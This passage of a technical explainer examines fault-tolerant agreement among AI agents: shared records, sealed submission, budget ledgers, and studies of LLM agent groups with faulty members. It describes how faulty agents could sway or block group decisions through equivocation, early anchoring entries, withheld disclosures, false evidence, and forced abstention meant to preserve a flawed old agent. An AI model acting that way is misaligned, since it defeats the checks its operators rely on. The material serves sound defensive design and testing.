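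Consensus sampling can work with a small group because its guarantee is weaker than convex validity. With three possible answers, convex validity for the probabilities needs four participants to tolerate one fault, the same number as for a budget divided among three risks. With thousands of possible answers, it would need thousands of participants, while consensus sampling can still work with three.

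Trimming works better than consensus sampling when the proposals are numbers. Suppose the seven participants from the first example are each certain of their limit, and the limits are 0, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 40 hours. With s = 5, at least five of the seven probabilities for any limit are zero, so Z is zero and consensus sampling always abstains. It cannot take into account that 5 and 6 hours are close.

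### Who can force abstention, and what it costs

In consensus sampling, faulty models can't block most answers if the safe ones overlap well and s is more than half of n. A designer who sets s lower for extra safety gives up this protection. With s = 1 in the example, the risk bound still holds, but C's zeros for a and b reduce Z to 0.01, so this single faulty model makes the algorithm abstain 95% of the time.

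One faulty participant can also make Conformal Social Choice refer a decision to a person. Suppose two honest models assign a probability of 90% to the right option and 10% to a wrong one, while a faulty model assigns 100% to the wrong one. The averages are 60% and 40%, so both options pass a threshold of 20% and the system refers the decision to a person. The guarantee also no longer applies if the model became faulty only after the system set its threshold.

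In Calibrated Collective Oversight, a faulty overseer can block actions by scoring them all very differently from the baseline. The block is temporary because λ falls with every harmless decision until the agent can act again, but a lower λ also gives less weight to the honest overseers' warnings.

Participants have a reason to cause disagreement if they prefer the result of abstaining. For example, if the company keeps running an old version of an agent whenever the group abstains, a participant that wants to preserve a flaw in the old version only has to prevent agreement on the new version.

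The fallback may itself be harmful, as when a medical system gives no answer in an emergency. The guarantee for Calibrated Collective Oversight assumes a harmless baseline, so it wouldn't apply there. Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based games with no option to do nothing. They used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that number. The method can then work without a harmless option, but the guarantee covers only avoidable harm.

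A company choosing R can weigh the harm of an unsafe answer against the harm of an abstention. In the worked example, one round gives 54% abstention and a 1% risk of an unsafe answer, while five rounds give 4.6% and 2.1%. One round is better only if an unsafe answer is more than about 46 times as bad as an abstention. The company also has to count repeated attempts, because running the algorithm again after it abstains has the same effect as adding rounds. Two attempts of five rounds each raise the risk bound in the example from 5% to 10%.

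## When participants act through a shared record instead of messages

The methods so far assume that participants send their proposals to one another or to an operator. Many groups of AI agents instead work through a record they can all read and write, such as a log, a folder of files, a message board or a company's live systems. A shared record prevents a faulty participant from telling different participants different things. But it lets participants see earlier entries before writing their own, and some entries may be actions that have already taken effect.

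### Why a common entry helps

Suppose A, B and C must set the limit on unattended hours. A and B are honest and propose 4 and 6, and C is faulty. If they exchange private unsigned messages, C can propose 0 to A and 40 to B. A then takes the median of 0, 4 and 6 and gets 4, while B takes the median of 4, 6 and 40 and gets 6. Pease and colleagues proved that no further exchange of such messages can reliably resolve this disagreement. If C has to write its figure on a board that everyone reads, A and B work from the same three numbers and get the same median, which lies between 4 and 6 whatever C writes.

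Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, trace the usual requirement of n > 3t to equivocation, and note that n > 2t is enough when a channel broadcasts every message to the whole group. The company's seven participants could then tolerate three faults instead of two. Trimming three numbers from each end of 0, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 40 leaves only the median, 6.

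For this to work, the board has to identify the author of each entry. If C can post under invented names, it can add three entries of 40, and the median of 4, 6, 40, 40 and 40 is 40. The board must also prevent changes to entries. Otherwise C can write 0, wait until A has read it, and replace it with 40 before B looks. Worse, as Ben-David and Nayak (2021) point out in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, a faulty participant that can write anywhere can erase all the other entries, so the honest participants can't communicate at all.

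The board also has to close at a fixed time, and every honest entry must arrive before then. Without a closing time, C can wait until A has read the board, then write 40 before B reads it. A sees only 4 and 6 and might settle on 5, while B sees 4, 6 and 40 and takes 6. A and B can't reliably fix this by agreeing to wait for C, because C may never write anything.

### What the underlying results assume

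Sometimes each participant can see only part of the group's communication, as when AI agents belong to different team channels. Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, study yes-or-no decisions in a network where each message reaches all of the sender's neighbours in the same form and on time. They prove that the group can tolerate t faults exactly when every participant has at least 2t neighbours and splitting the network requires removing at least ⌊3t/2⌋ + 1 participants. With private messages, splitting the network must require removing at least 2t + 1 participants, and the group must have at least 3t + 1 members.

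Five participants in a ring, numbered 1 to 5, can tolerate one fault if neighbours overhear one another, but not if they use private messages. Suppose participant 1 sends a message to participant 4 by both routes, one through 2 and 3 and the other through 5. If 3 alters the message, 2 overhears the altered version and reports this to 1. Participant 1 then knows that either 2 or 3 is lying, but not which. Since there is only one fault, 5 is honest, and 1 can trust whatever 4 sends back through 5.

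When every participant hears every other, the two conditions reduce to n ≥ 2t + 1, a result Khan and colleagues credit to Rabin and Ben-Or. They also cover a mixed case in which some faulty participants can still send private messages. A company would face this case if its agents had to use a common board but a few could also contact others directly.

These results assume that messages arrive on time. Malkhi, Merritt and Reiter (2003), in *Objects shared by Byzantine processes*, began the study of shared records whose users may be both faulty and arbitrarily slow. Each entry in their model has an access list that fixes who may write to it. One kind of entry, a *sticky bit*, keeps the first value anyone writes and ignores later ones. *Tight Bounds for Shared Memory Systems Accessed by Byzantine Processes*, by Alon, Merritt and colleagues, reports that the first construction from sticky bits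 needed (2t + 1)(t + 1) participants to tolerate t faulty ones, or 15 for two faults. Their own construction needs only 3t + 1, or seven for two faults, and no construction that achieves strong unanimity can use fewer.

Seven participants are also needed with private messages, so permanent entries alone don't reduce the size of the group when participants can be late. A blank space on the board is as ambiguous as the missing vote in the example of the three committees, since its owner may be faulty or just slow. Ben-David and Nayak note that the bound of n > 3t holds even if faulty participants can only stop. The median of three proposals is therefore safe only on a board with a reliable closing time.

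A group that can't rely on entries arriving on time can still work with 2t + 1 participants if it accepts a much weaker guarantee. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) examined what a group gains when some mechanism prevents equivocation. *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains that when n is 3t or less and messages can be late, neither such a mechanism nor signatures that a recipient can show to others as proof are sufficient alone.

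Each participant attaches to every message a signed history of all it has sent and received. Recipients check that the message follows from that history under the agreed procedure and ignore it if it doesn't, so a faulty participant can do little more than stop sending messages. This check works for mechanical steps such as counting votes or trimming a list, but it can't establish whether a language model's proposal is its honest judgement, because no recipient can recompute that judgement from the history.

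Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement*, apply this method to data centres where computers can read and write one another's memory directly. Each participant has a region of memory that everyone can read and only it can write. Since a faulty participant can still overwrite its own entry, the others have to cross-check it:

1. The sender signs its value and writes it in its own region.
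2. Each of the others copies the value into its own region and signs the copy.
3. Each then reads all the copies. If it finds at least t + 1 matching copies and no conflicting one, it writes a signed proof.
4. A participant that finds t + 1 such proofs combines them into a second proof and accepts the value.

Suppose C writes 4 for A to copy and then replaces it with 40 for B. Both A and B write their copies before they read anyone else's, so whichever writes second will see the other's copy and refuse to sign a proof. Two conflicting values therefore can't both be accepted. Ben-David and Nayak show that this argument depends on shared memory. Tamper-proof hardware that numbers each participant's messages also prevents equivocation, but if the network is slow enough, two honest participants may each proceed before hearing from the other.

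All of these results require known authors. Their other assumptions differ.

| Result | What stops equivocation | Needs punctual messages | Needs signatures | Participants | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, if all are neighbours | Everyone hears the same message | Yes | No | 2t + 1 | Strong unanimity |
| Alon and colleagues | Entries that nobody can overwrite | No | No | 3t + 1 | Strong unanimity |
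| Clement and colleagues | Any reliable mechanism | No | Yes | 2t + 1 | Weak |
| Aguilera and colleagues | Cross-checked entries with one writer each | No | Yes | 2t + 1 | Weak |

The last two guarantee agreement even when messages are late, but they need random choices, or a network that eventually delivers messages on time, to be sure of finishing. Under weak validity, A and B could still agree on C's 40 hours as the limit.

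The record must also be reliable. Aguilera and colleagues keep copies in several memories, and a majority must keep working, so a system with three memories can lose one. They assume that a broken memory stops answering rather than returning false data. If whoever runs the record can show different participants different versions, equivocation is possible again. Participants also can't avoid the n > 3t bound by building the record out of private unsigned messages, because three of them could then use it to do what Pease and colleagues proved impossible.

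### What a shared record does not change

A shared record doesn't change the requirement n > ωt for a safe decision, because the proof already assumes that everyone has the same list. Even with a perfect record, the three participants who each want the whole testing budget for a different risk need a fourth member to tolerate one fault. A record helps most when the proposals are single numbers, because ω is then only 2 and equivocation was the reason more than 3t participants were needed.

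### Early entries influence later ones

On an open board, participants can read earlier entries before they write. Suppose four participants have to set the time limit. A, B and C are honest and think it should be 4, 5 and 6 hours respectively, while D is faulty and wants a long limit. If all four write without seeing the others' figures and D writes 20, dropping the lowest and highest figures leaves 5 and 6.

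Now suppose B and C read the board after A writes 4 and D writes 20. Each wonders whether D knows something it doesn't and raises its own figure by 7 hours. The entries are now 4, 12, 13 and 20, and trimming leaves 12 and 13. The rule removes D's entry in both cases, but in the second, D's influence on B and C has already more than doubled the result.

This outcome satisfies convex validity if the honest range spans the honest participants' entries, because D has stretched that range from 4–6 to 4–13. It violates convex validity if the range spans what those participants thought before they read the board. A designer who uses an open board should state which range they mean, since only the second limits D's influence.

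The median's protection against exaggeration also fails here. The argument that nobody gains by misreporting depends on the other proposals being fixed, but an early entry on an open board can change them. A committee that privately favours 8 hours may do better by writing 20 first. In a yes-or-no vote, later participants may follow the first few, so that seven endorsements carry little more information than two. This raises e, He and Yu's term for the number of honest participants that may endorse the same wrong proposal.

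Writing last brings a different advantage, which is seeing the other entries first. If two honest participants have written 4 and 8, a faulty third can set the median to any figure between them, such as 7.5, by writing that figure. In a vote, the last participant can see which option is one endorsement short of the quorum.

Reading other entries can also improve honest judgement. If A attaches a log showing the agent failing after five hours, B and C should take it into account. The company can keep much of this benefit by having participants publish their evidence first and their figures later. D may publish false evidence, but the others can try to check it, which they couldn't do if D gave only the figure 20.

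### Sealed submission and its limits

To keep figures hidden until everyone has committed to one, the group can use *sealed submission*:

1. Each participant picks a long random number. It computes a digital fingerprint of its name, its proposal and the random number together, and writes only the fingerprint on the board.
2. When the board closes, each participant discloses its proposal and its random number.
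3. Everyone recomputes the fingerprints and discards any entry that doesn't match.

The random number is necessary because there are few plausible proposals. If limits run from 0 to 24 hours in steps of a tenth of an hour, there are only 241 of them, and without the random number anyone could compute all the fingerprints and look for a match. Including the name prevents copying. Without it, D could post A's fingerprint as its own, wait for A to disclose, and then disclose the same thing.

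A faulty participant can still refuse to disclose after it has seen the other proposals. Suppose D sealed 20 and the others disclose 4, 5 and 6. If D discloses too, the median is 5.5, and if it doesn't, the median of the remaining three is 5. Both lie in the honest range, but D can choose between them. If t participants collude, they can choose among up to 2ᵗ results. In a vote, D could withhold the endorsement needed to complete a quorum.

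*Secret sharing* removes this choice. Each participant splits its sealed proposal into pieces and gives one to every member, so that t pieces reveal nothing but a larger number is enough to recover the proposal. The honest participants can then open D's entry without its help. *Asynchronous MPC with a Strict Honest Majority* (Backes, Bendun and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do this with t below n/2 when messages can be late, provided a mechanism prevents equivocation. It is simpler to have a trusted operator keep all proposals until the deadline, but the operator could leak them to a late writer.

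Sealing does not limit what participants learn elsewhere. Two agents that use the same folder may find each other's drafts there, and colluding participants can agree on their figures in advance. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake even without seeing one another's answers.

The protection also ends once the figures are disclosed. If participants then discuss and revise them, D can argue openly for a limit of 20 hours. The company could allow revisions but require the final limit to stay within the safe area of the sealed figures, here 5 to 6 hours. That would also prevent participants from acting on a good argument that all their first figures were wrong. To act on such an argument, they would have to publish the new evidence and hold another sealed round.

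### When entries are actions

Sealing isn't possible when the entry is itself an action. An agent that sends a payment, deletes a file or changes a setting has altered the environment before anyone else can object, and a later vote against a payment doesn't return the money.

Suppose two honest agents share a budget of 100. Each sees that nobody has spent anything yet, and each spends 80. Both payments are within the limit, but they total 160. Trimming doesn't help because neither agent is faulty and the two payments are identical. The validity condition is wrong. It requires x₁ ≤ 100 and x₂ ≤ 100, but it should require x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100. For actions, the validity condition must cover the combined result, and software has to check it before each action takes effect.

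The same problem occurs when decisions don't involve numbers. If one agent switches off the main server for maintenance because the backup is running, and another switches off the backup because the main server is running, the service goes down even though both agents followed the rules.

Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that agents that each check only their own use can't protect a shared budget, and tests this on teams of language models. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands per run. When the team could see the running total, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of five runs still went over. When software blocked the 21st command, every run stopped at 20.

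That last result follows from the design, since no team could get past the refusal. The informative findings are that visible information wasn't enough and that enforcement didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task. The evidence is thin because the paper is a preprint by one researcher at a company, and these results come from five runs per condition with a single model.

In an earlier round of the same study, the software limited an internal count rather than the actual commands, of which the teams issued 22 to 67, so the check made no difference. A designer has to state joint validity in the same units as the harm it is meant to prevent.

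### Ledgers, quotas and versions

The software that enforced the limit acted as a *ledger*, which records the total and refuses any action that would take it over the limit. In the two-payment example, a ledger accepts the first 80 and refuses the second. The alternative is to divide the budget into *quotas* beforehand, so that each agent can check its own use independently. In another set of runs, Heng gave the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6, and no team exceeded 20.

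The two remedies differ more when an agent may be faulty, a case the study did not test. With a ledger, a faulty agent can use up the entire budget in one valid payment of 100. If five agents have quotas of 20 each, it can waste only its own 20, but an honest agent that needs 30 can't get it, even if others have money to spare. Participants can set the quotas using the safe-area rule for budgets.

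A ledger has to check the balance and record the payment in a single step. If it checks two payments before recording either, both will pass even when the balance covers only one. For actions that depend on more than a balance, databases use version numbers. Each proposed action lists everything the agent relied on, with the version it read. In a single step, the software confirms that all those versions are still current and makes the change. Heng shows that the result is then the same as if the agents had acted one at a time.

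In the server example, the first agent to act switches off the main server, which changes that server's version. The software then refuses the second agent's action because that action relied on the old version. This works only if the second agent listed the main server, which it read but did not intend to change, among the things its action depended on. For a language model, the list should include everything in its context that influenced the action, such as a price it read several turns earlier, but it is hard to determine what influenced the action.

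A test with a simulated telephone company shows what happens without such a list. Heng changed a fact about the customer's account after the AI assistant had read it. Checks of the current rules let the assistant act on the outdated information in all ten episodes, because the action itself was still permitted. Version checks stopped it every time. In another 15 episodes, something silently undid a change the assistant had made. With rule checks alone, the assistant almost always ended the task, treating the work as done. When the software notified it that the change had been undone, it redid the change in all 15. Heng caused these failures deliberately, so the test doesn't show how common they are.

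### When checking each pair is not enough

Some conflicts involve no shared total. Suppose agents A and B must use the same file format, B and C must use the same format, and A and C must use different ones. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. As with the cycles in rankings, checking one pair at a time won't reveal the contradiction.

In one of Heng's experiments, agents matched terms from several technical vocabularies, and each agent call saw only one pair of vocabularies. In 9 of 40 tasks, the merged result treated two different terms from the same vocabulary as equivalent. Checking each pair separately found none of these errors, but checking the whole network found all nine. Repair was less successful because every agent involved deleted its own link, removing 47 links in total to fix the nine errors. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left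 no errors of this kind.

Checking agents in pairs is enough if the overlaps between them form a tree, as they do when every agent reconciles its work only with a coordinator that holds all the shared information. A coordinator that receives only summaries doesn't provide the same protection.

### When the record leaves something out

Even honest agents that cooperate fully can't act correctly on a fact that none of them can see. Heng proves that an agent can guarantee a valid action exactly when some action is valid in all the situations that look the same to it. This has the same form as the similarity condition of Civit and colleagues, with situations in place of possible lists of honest proposals. If k situations look alike and each requires a different action, no method can guarantee better than a one-in-k chance of being right.

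To test this, Heng gave a model a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and asked which version was current. With the last change hidden, three answers were equally plausible. The model got 12 to 17 of 40 tasks right, about as many as guessing would, even when it reasoned for longer or worked with a second model as a verifier. A majority vote among five samples was right on 13 of 39. When one added sentence named the current version, the model solved all 40.

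Such a gap can also lead participants to make the same mistake. In 76 of 80 follow-up tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered as if the hidden change had not happened, which was always wrong. Several copies with this habit would agree and could form a quorum for the wrong answer. Before adding participants, a designer should therefore check whether the record contains the facts the decision depends on.

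### Voting on actions before they happen

A group may want to vote on each action instead of relying on one piece of software. The overlap between quorums then only partly protects a shared budget. Suppose seven participants, two of them faulty, approve payments with a quorum of five, and no honest participant endorses payments totaling more than 100. Two payments of 80 can't both pass, because any two quorums share at least one honest participant.

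However, three payments of 40 can all pass, bringing the group's spending to 120. If both faulty participants endorse everything, each payment needs only three honest endorsements, or nine in total. The five honest participants can give up to ten, because each may endorse two payments without going over 100.

Numbering the payments prevents this. Participants endorse a particular payment as number 12, for example, and an honest participant endorses only one payment for each number. Two payments can't both become number 12, and participants check the candidates for number 13 against the balance that number 12 left. If endorsements are split among several candidates, every candidate might fall short of the quorum, so the group needs a rule for trying again.

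The record itself can also enforce the condition. In *Sharing Memory between Byzantine Processes using Policy-Enforced Tuple Spaces*, Bessani, Correia and colleagues protect a shared space with detailed access policies. According to Ben-David and Nayak, a policy can depend on what the space already contains as well as on who is asking, so it could block a payment of 80 when only 20 remains. The group then has to trust whatever enforces the policy, just as it has to trust the board.

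A record that everyone can read may reveal too much. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, consider hospitals that share medical data. One rule might require proof of a patient's consent before anyone processes a file whose name refers to cancer patients. Anyone who reads that rule learns that the patient has cancer, so the hospitals can't copy every rule to every participant. In their framework, agents need consensus only on a small set of agreements and share other policy statements with those who need them. An agent justifies each action with enough of these statements for any observer to verify that it had permission, and later statements can't invalidate that proof. This suits consent and access rights but seems less suitable for a shared budget, where one agent's payment can make another's impermissible.

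Checks take time, and some actions don't need them. Heng applies a classical rule that two agents can safely work in parallel if neither changes anything the other reads or changes. Two agents that write separate reports from the same fixed data meet this condition, but two that draw on one budget do not. Agents whose work overlaps can still prepare their actions in parallel if the software checks versions before execution, but they'll have to redo some work when their actions conflict.

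## Testing whether a group of AI agents meets the condition

The guarantees described so far hold only if honest participants follow the procedure, and a language model given the procedure as a prompt may not follow it. A designer therefore has to run the group and check separately whether it reached a decision in time, whether all honest participants reached the same decision, and whether that decision satisfies the validity condition.

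Many experiments instead measure task accuracy, which is how often the group answers a question correctly. A valid decision can still be wrong, because the right answer lies outside the honest range when all honest participants err in the same direction.

### Letting the models negotiate

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tests negotiation with a number game. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. No agent has a stake in any particular number. A result counts as valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it (honest-input validity).

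When no agents were faulty, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt said that everyone was honest, but in 59.1% when it warned that some agents might be faulty, although none were. Agreement also took about twice as long with the warning.

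The researchers then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B, and report that even one faulty agent made agreement collapse. Most failed games ended without a decision, and few games ended with an invalid result. The low number of invalid results doesn't show that the groups resist manipulation, because a group that rarely decides has few chances to decide wrongly.

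The stopping rule may explain why some games ended without a decision, since faulty agents can keep voting to continue. With one faulty agent among nine, six votes to stop end the game, so it can end even if two of the eight honest agents vote to continue. With three faulty agents among eleven, or four among twelve, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. The prompt that warned of faulty agents was also inconsistent. One line required all agents to propose the same number to win, which a faulty agent would never do, while another required this only of the honest agents.

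In theory, these groups could have done much better. Messages always arrived on time, and faulty agents could not send different messages to different agents. Under these conditions, an honest majority is enough to agree on a number in the honest range, so even four faulty agents among twelve need not prevent a decision. Honest-input validity is harder to guarantee. With 51 possible numbers and one faulty agent, it would require 52 participants. But most games with faulty agents ended before the difference between these two requirements mattered.

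The study tests only two fairly small models, both from the same family, and only one faulty strategy. The number of runs is unclear. The paper reports 25 per configuration, but two models, three group sizes and two prompts would then give 300 runs without faults, not 600.

### Newer models

In a game where the agents had conflicting interests, those running a more recent model agreed far more often than those running older ones. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents choose between red and blue. If all of them settled on one colour within 50 rounds, those who preferred it earned £0.20 and the rest £0.15. Otherwise nobody earned anything. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. GPT-5.6 Sol reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games (72%), while six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160 (8%).

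How the agents were connected made a large difference even for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a network with a few well-connected agents, it reached unanimity in 28 of 30 games without messages and in all 30 when neighbours could exchange messages. In a network of nine tightly linked groups of four, it never reached unanimity without messages, but it did in 18 of 30 games with them. Agents that follow the majority of their neighbours can get stuck when different parts of the network settle on different colours.

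The open models succeeded mostly when every message went to the whole group. With this setup, Mistral Large reached unanimity in 28 of 30 games, but in only 13 when agents could also write to individual neighbours. This is a reason to give agents a shared message board without private channels.

The game had no faulty agents, and each colour had honest supporters, so any unanimous result was valid. GPT-5.6 Sol did well partly because it readily gave up its preferred colour. The same readiness could help a faulty participant, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

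Agreement between honest models doesn't ensure that they stay within the range of their original proposals. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their confidence in a statement after reading another agent's view. The influence of that view is

λ = (new confidence − old confidence) / (other agent's confidence − old confidence).

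If a model starts at 40% and the other agent states 60%, averaging gives a result between those figures, so λ is between 0 and 1. A move to 70% gives λ = 1.5, and a move to 30% gives λ = −0.5. Dhayalkar found that models often left the range of opinions they had seen, and sometimes moved away from the other agent's position. Negotiation can therefore violate convex validity even when no agent is faulty.

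Dhayalkar also used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the population became confident in false statements whatever the network's structure. This result extrapolates from small models, so it may not apply to newer ones.

### Adding a protocol around the agents

A filter can help models agree and still leave the decision to them. Anand and Pappas ran a similar number game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B. In the filtered version, before each honest agent saw the list of numbers, ordinary code removed the B lowest and B highest, where B is the number of faulty agents. In one set of tests with two faulty agents, the honest agents agreed in 1 of 10 runs without the filter and in all 10 with it. With four faulty agents, they agreed in 3 of 10 runs without the filter and in all 10 with it.

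Without the filter, groups with six faulty agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Overestimating the number of faulty agents did no apparent harm. When the code always removed six numbers from each end, the honest agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four faulty agents.

These tests measure agreement but not validity. Anand and Pappas count a result as valid if all honest agents end with the same number, wherever that number came from. The filtered list stays within the range of honest proposals for that round, but the model can still choose a number outside that range. The faulty agents were also easy to filter because they pushed towards 0 or 50 and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

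*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *CP-WBFT*, a form of confidence-weighted voting, for questions whose answers have no order. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. An agent's confidence can be self-reported or estimated by a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

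The tests used seven agents. Six counted as Byzantine, but they were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo when the stronger model was GPT-4o-mini, and did not lie or collude. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions on which the stronger model did much better. When all agents could communicate, average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 70% to 90% with stated confidence, and from 14.3% to 100% with the probe. On questions about handling safe and unsafe requests, stated confidence raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 30%, and in some other networks it lowered it.

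The starting accuracy of 14.3% is one in seven, as it would be if the strong model were always right and the six weak ones always wrong. The result suggests that the probe can identify a stronger model on selected questions, but not that a group can withstand six liars out of seven. Relying on stated confidence fails against even one liar, because the liar only has to claim more confidence than the others. A probe avoids this problem only if the faulty participant cannot tamper with it.

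*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests this attack and proposes a defence called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores how confident the neighbours claim to be. It discards up to F answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, where F is the largest number of faulty neighbours the designer expects. It then revises its answer using the rest.

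The paper requires agents to have enough connections to form an *(F + 1)-robust* network. This means that for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Information can then spread even after every agent has ignored F neighbours, and the agents don't all have to be connected to each other.

The comparison with CP-WBFT used seven agents, F = 3 and six rounds. Faulty agents repeated a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. The table shows how often the final majority answer was correct when all agents were connected.

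| Mathematics test | Agents | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | 4 GPT-4o-mini, 2 GPT-3.5-turbo, 1 faulty | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B, 1 faulty | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 faulty | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Results were similar on a network with fewer links. The results measure accuracy, not validity. The method ensures that the receiver judges each remaining answer to be at least as good as the worst answer from a reliable agent. It doesn't guarantee accuracy or validity, and an overconfident agent can still discard the right answer.

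In the HMMT-25 test, all four honest agents answered every question correctly before they communicated. A majority vote on these first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three. Six rounds of communication reduced the honest agents' accuracy to 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT. The procedure also took 91 model calls per question, while a vote on first answers would take seven.

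Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, selects an answer without negotiation. Its evaluators score each worker's answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. Code then combines each answer's scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' lists of scores, and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote on a leader's proposal. These baselines were simulations that assumed the leader's answer had a particular rank among the workers' answers. The seven-point lead over the two-thirds vote could be due to chance. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were faulty, whereas the simulated leader-based systems took longer with each consecutive faulty leader.

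Jo and Park also tested one example question by adding faulty evaluators to eight honest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six faulty evaluators, but with seven it chose a faulty worker's answer, even though most evaluators were still honest. An honest majority prevents the geometric median from moving arbitrarily far, but a smaller shift can still change which answer ranks first. The honest evaluators also disagreed widely, with total scores for one correct answer ranging from 19 to 100.

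The geometric median can fall outside the honest range when there is more than one criterion. Suppose five honest evaluators score an answer 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 on the first criterion, and all give it 10 on the second. Two faulty evaluators give it 10 on the first and 20 on the second. The geometric median on the second criterion is then about 10.35, although every honest evaluator gave 10. The error is small, but a system that must satisfy convex validity would have to use the safe area instead.

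### Negotiate, or only propose

When all participants have the same evidence and the proposals are numbers, the test results support having models propose and ordinary code decide. In the game from *Can AI Agents Agree?*, code could collect the starting numbers and return the middle one, or the lower of the two middle ones if the count is even. Without faulty agents, this would produce valid agreement in every run instead of 41.6% of runs. With eight honest agents and up to four faulty ones, the result would always lie within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

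Using code also takes far fewer model calls. Asking eight agents for one number each takes eight calls, while negotiating for all 50 rounds takes 800, because each agent proposes and votes in every round.

Another argument against negotiation is that models may agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave agents the beliefs that real people had brought to a discussion. The agents reached full consensus far more often than those people had, and their consensus was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Part of the gap arose because some people did not take part in the discussion, but a substantial gap remained after excluding the groups those people were in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such false consensus to both conformity and shared models.

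Negotiation is most useful when each participant knows something the others don't. Suppose four participants estimate how many workers a shift needs. They all start from 10, and each knows of a different contract that requires two more. Each proposes 12, but the shift needs 18. The honest range contains only 12, so any rule that satisfies convex validity must return 12. To reach 18, the participants have to share what they know before they make their proposals.

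*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models and three Claude 5.5 models on tasks of this kind. In the *pooling* task, four agents had to combine private facts to estimate staffing for three roles. In the *reconciliation* task, six agents also had to recognise that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. After ten rounds, code took the median of the agents' estimates for each role. The result counted as accurate if every median was within one worker of the right answer, and the agents counted as agreeing if their own estimates for each role differed by no more than one worker.

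| Task | Agents exchanged | Accurate | Agreed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Numbers and explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Pooling | Numbers only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Reconciliation | Numbers and explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Reconciliation | Numbers only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Each row covers 240 runs. When the explanations were replaced with a fixed sentence containing no facts, only one run across both tasks gave an accurate result, so longer messages alone didn't produce the benefit. In the reconciliation task with explanations, Claude Sonnet groups met both criteria in all 40 runs and Claude Opus groups in 38, but no GPT-5.6 model did so in more than five. Even the newest models tested can therefore fail to agree when no attacker is present.

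In 30% of the reconciliation runs with explanations, the median was accurate although the agents still disagreed. Code that takes the median can therefore produce a good decision without consensus. But discussion can also make the result worse. Of the 193 groups in these runs whose median was accurate at some point, 37 later had an inaccurate median for at least one round.

Gao did not include faulty agents, which could exploit the trust that makes pooling work. In the staffing example, a participant could invent a contract that requires 20 more workers. If the others believe it, all their proposals rise by 20, and trimming can't remove the error. None of the tests with 2026 models described here both includes faulty agents and checks the honest range.

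A company can have the agents discuss the evidence to establish the facts, then submit sealed proposals, which code turns into a decision. When all the agents already have the same evidence, the company can skip the discussion, which takes time and creates opportunities for manipulation.

### A test procedure

A company can test either design in the same way:

1. Before the first run, write down t, the validity condition, the deadline, and how close two results must be to count as the same. Decide whether an abstention counts as a completed decision.
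2. Have every participant seal a proposal before it reads anything from the others. If they then discuss, collect a second sealed proposal afterwards. The first set shows their independent judgements, and the second shows how the discussion changed them.
3. Replace up to t participants with faulty ones that the tester controls. Have them try extreme values, values near the edge of the honest range, silence, false evidence and false confidence. If the system has private channels, have them equivocate too. Include runs without faults, and some with t + 1 faulty participants to see what happens when the assumption fails.
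4. For each run, record completion, agreement and range separately. If the right answer is known, record accuracy too.

For example, suppose the five honest participants sealed proposals of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8 hours.

| Final limits of the five honest participants | Completed | Agreed | In range |
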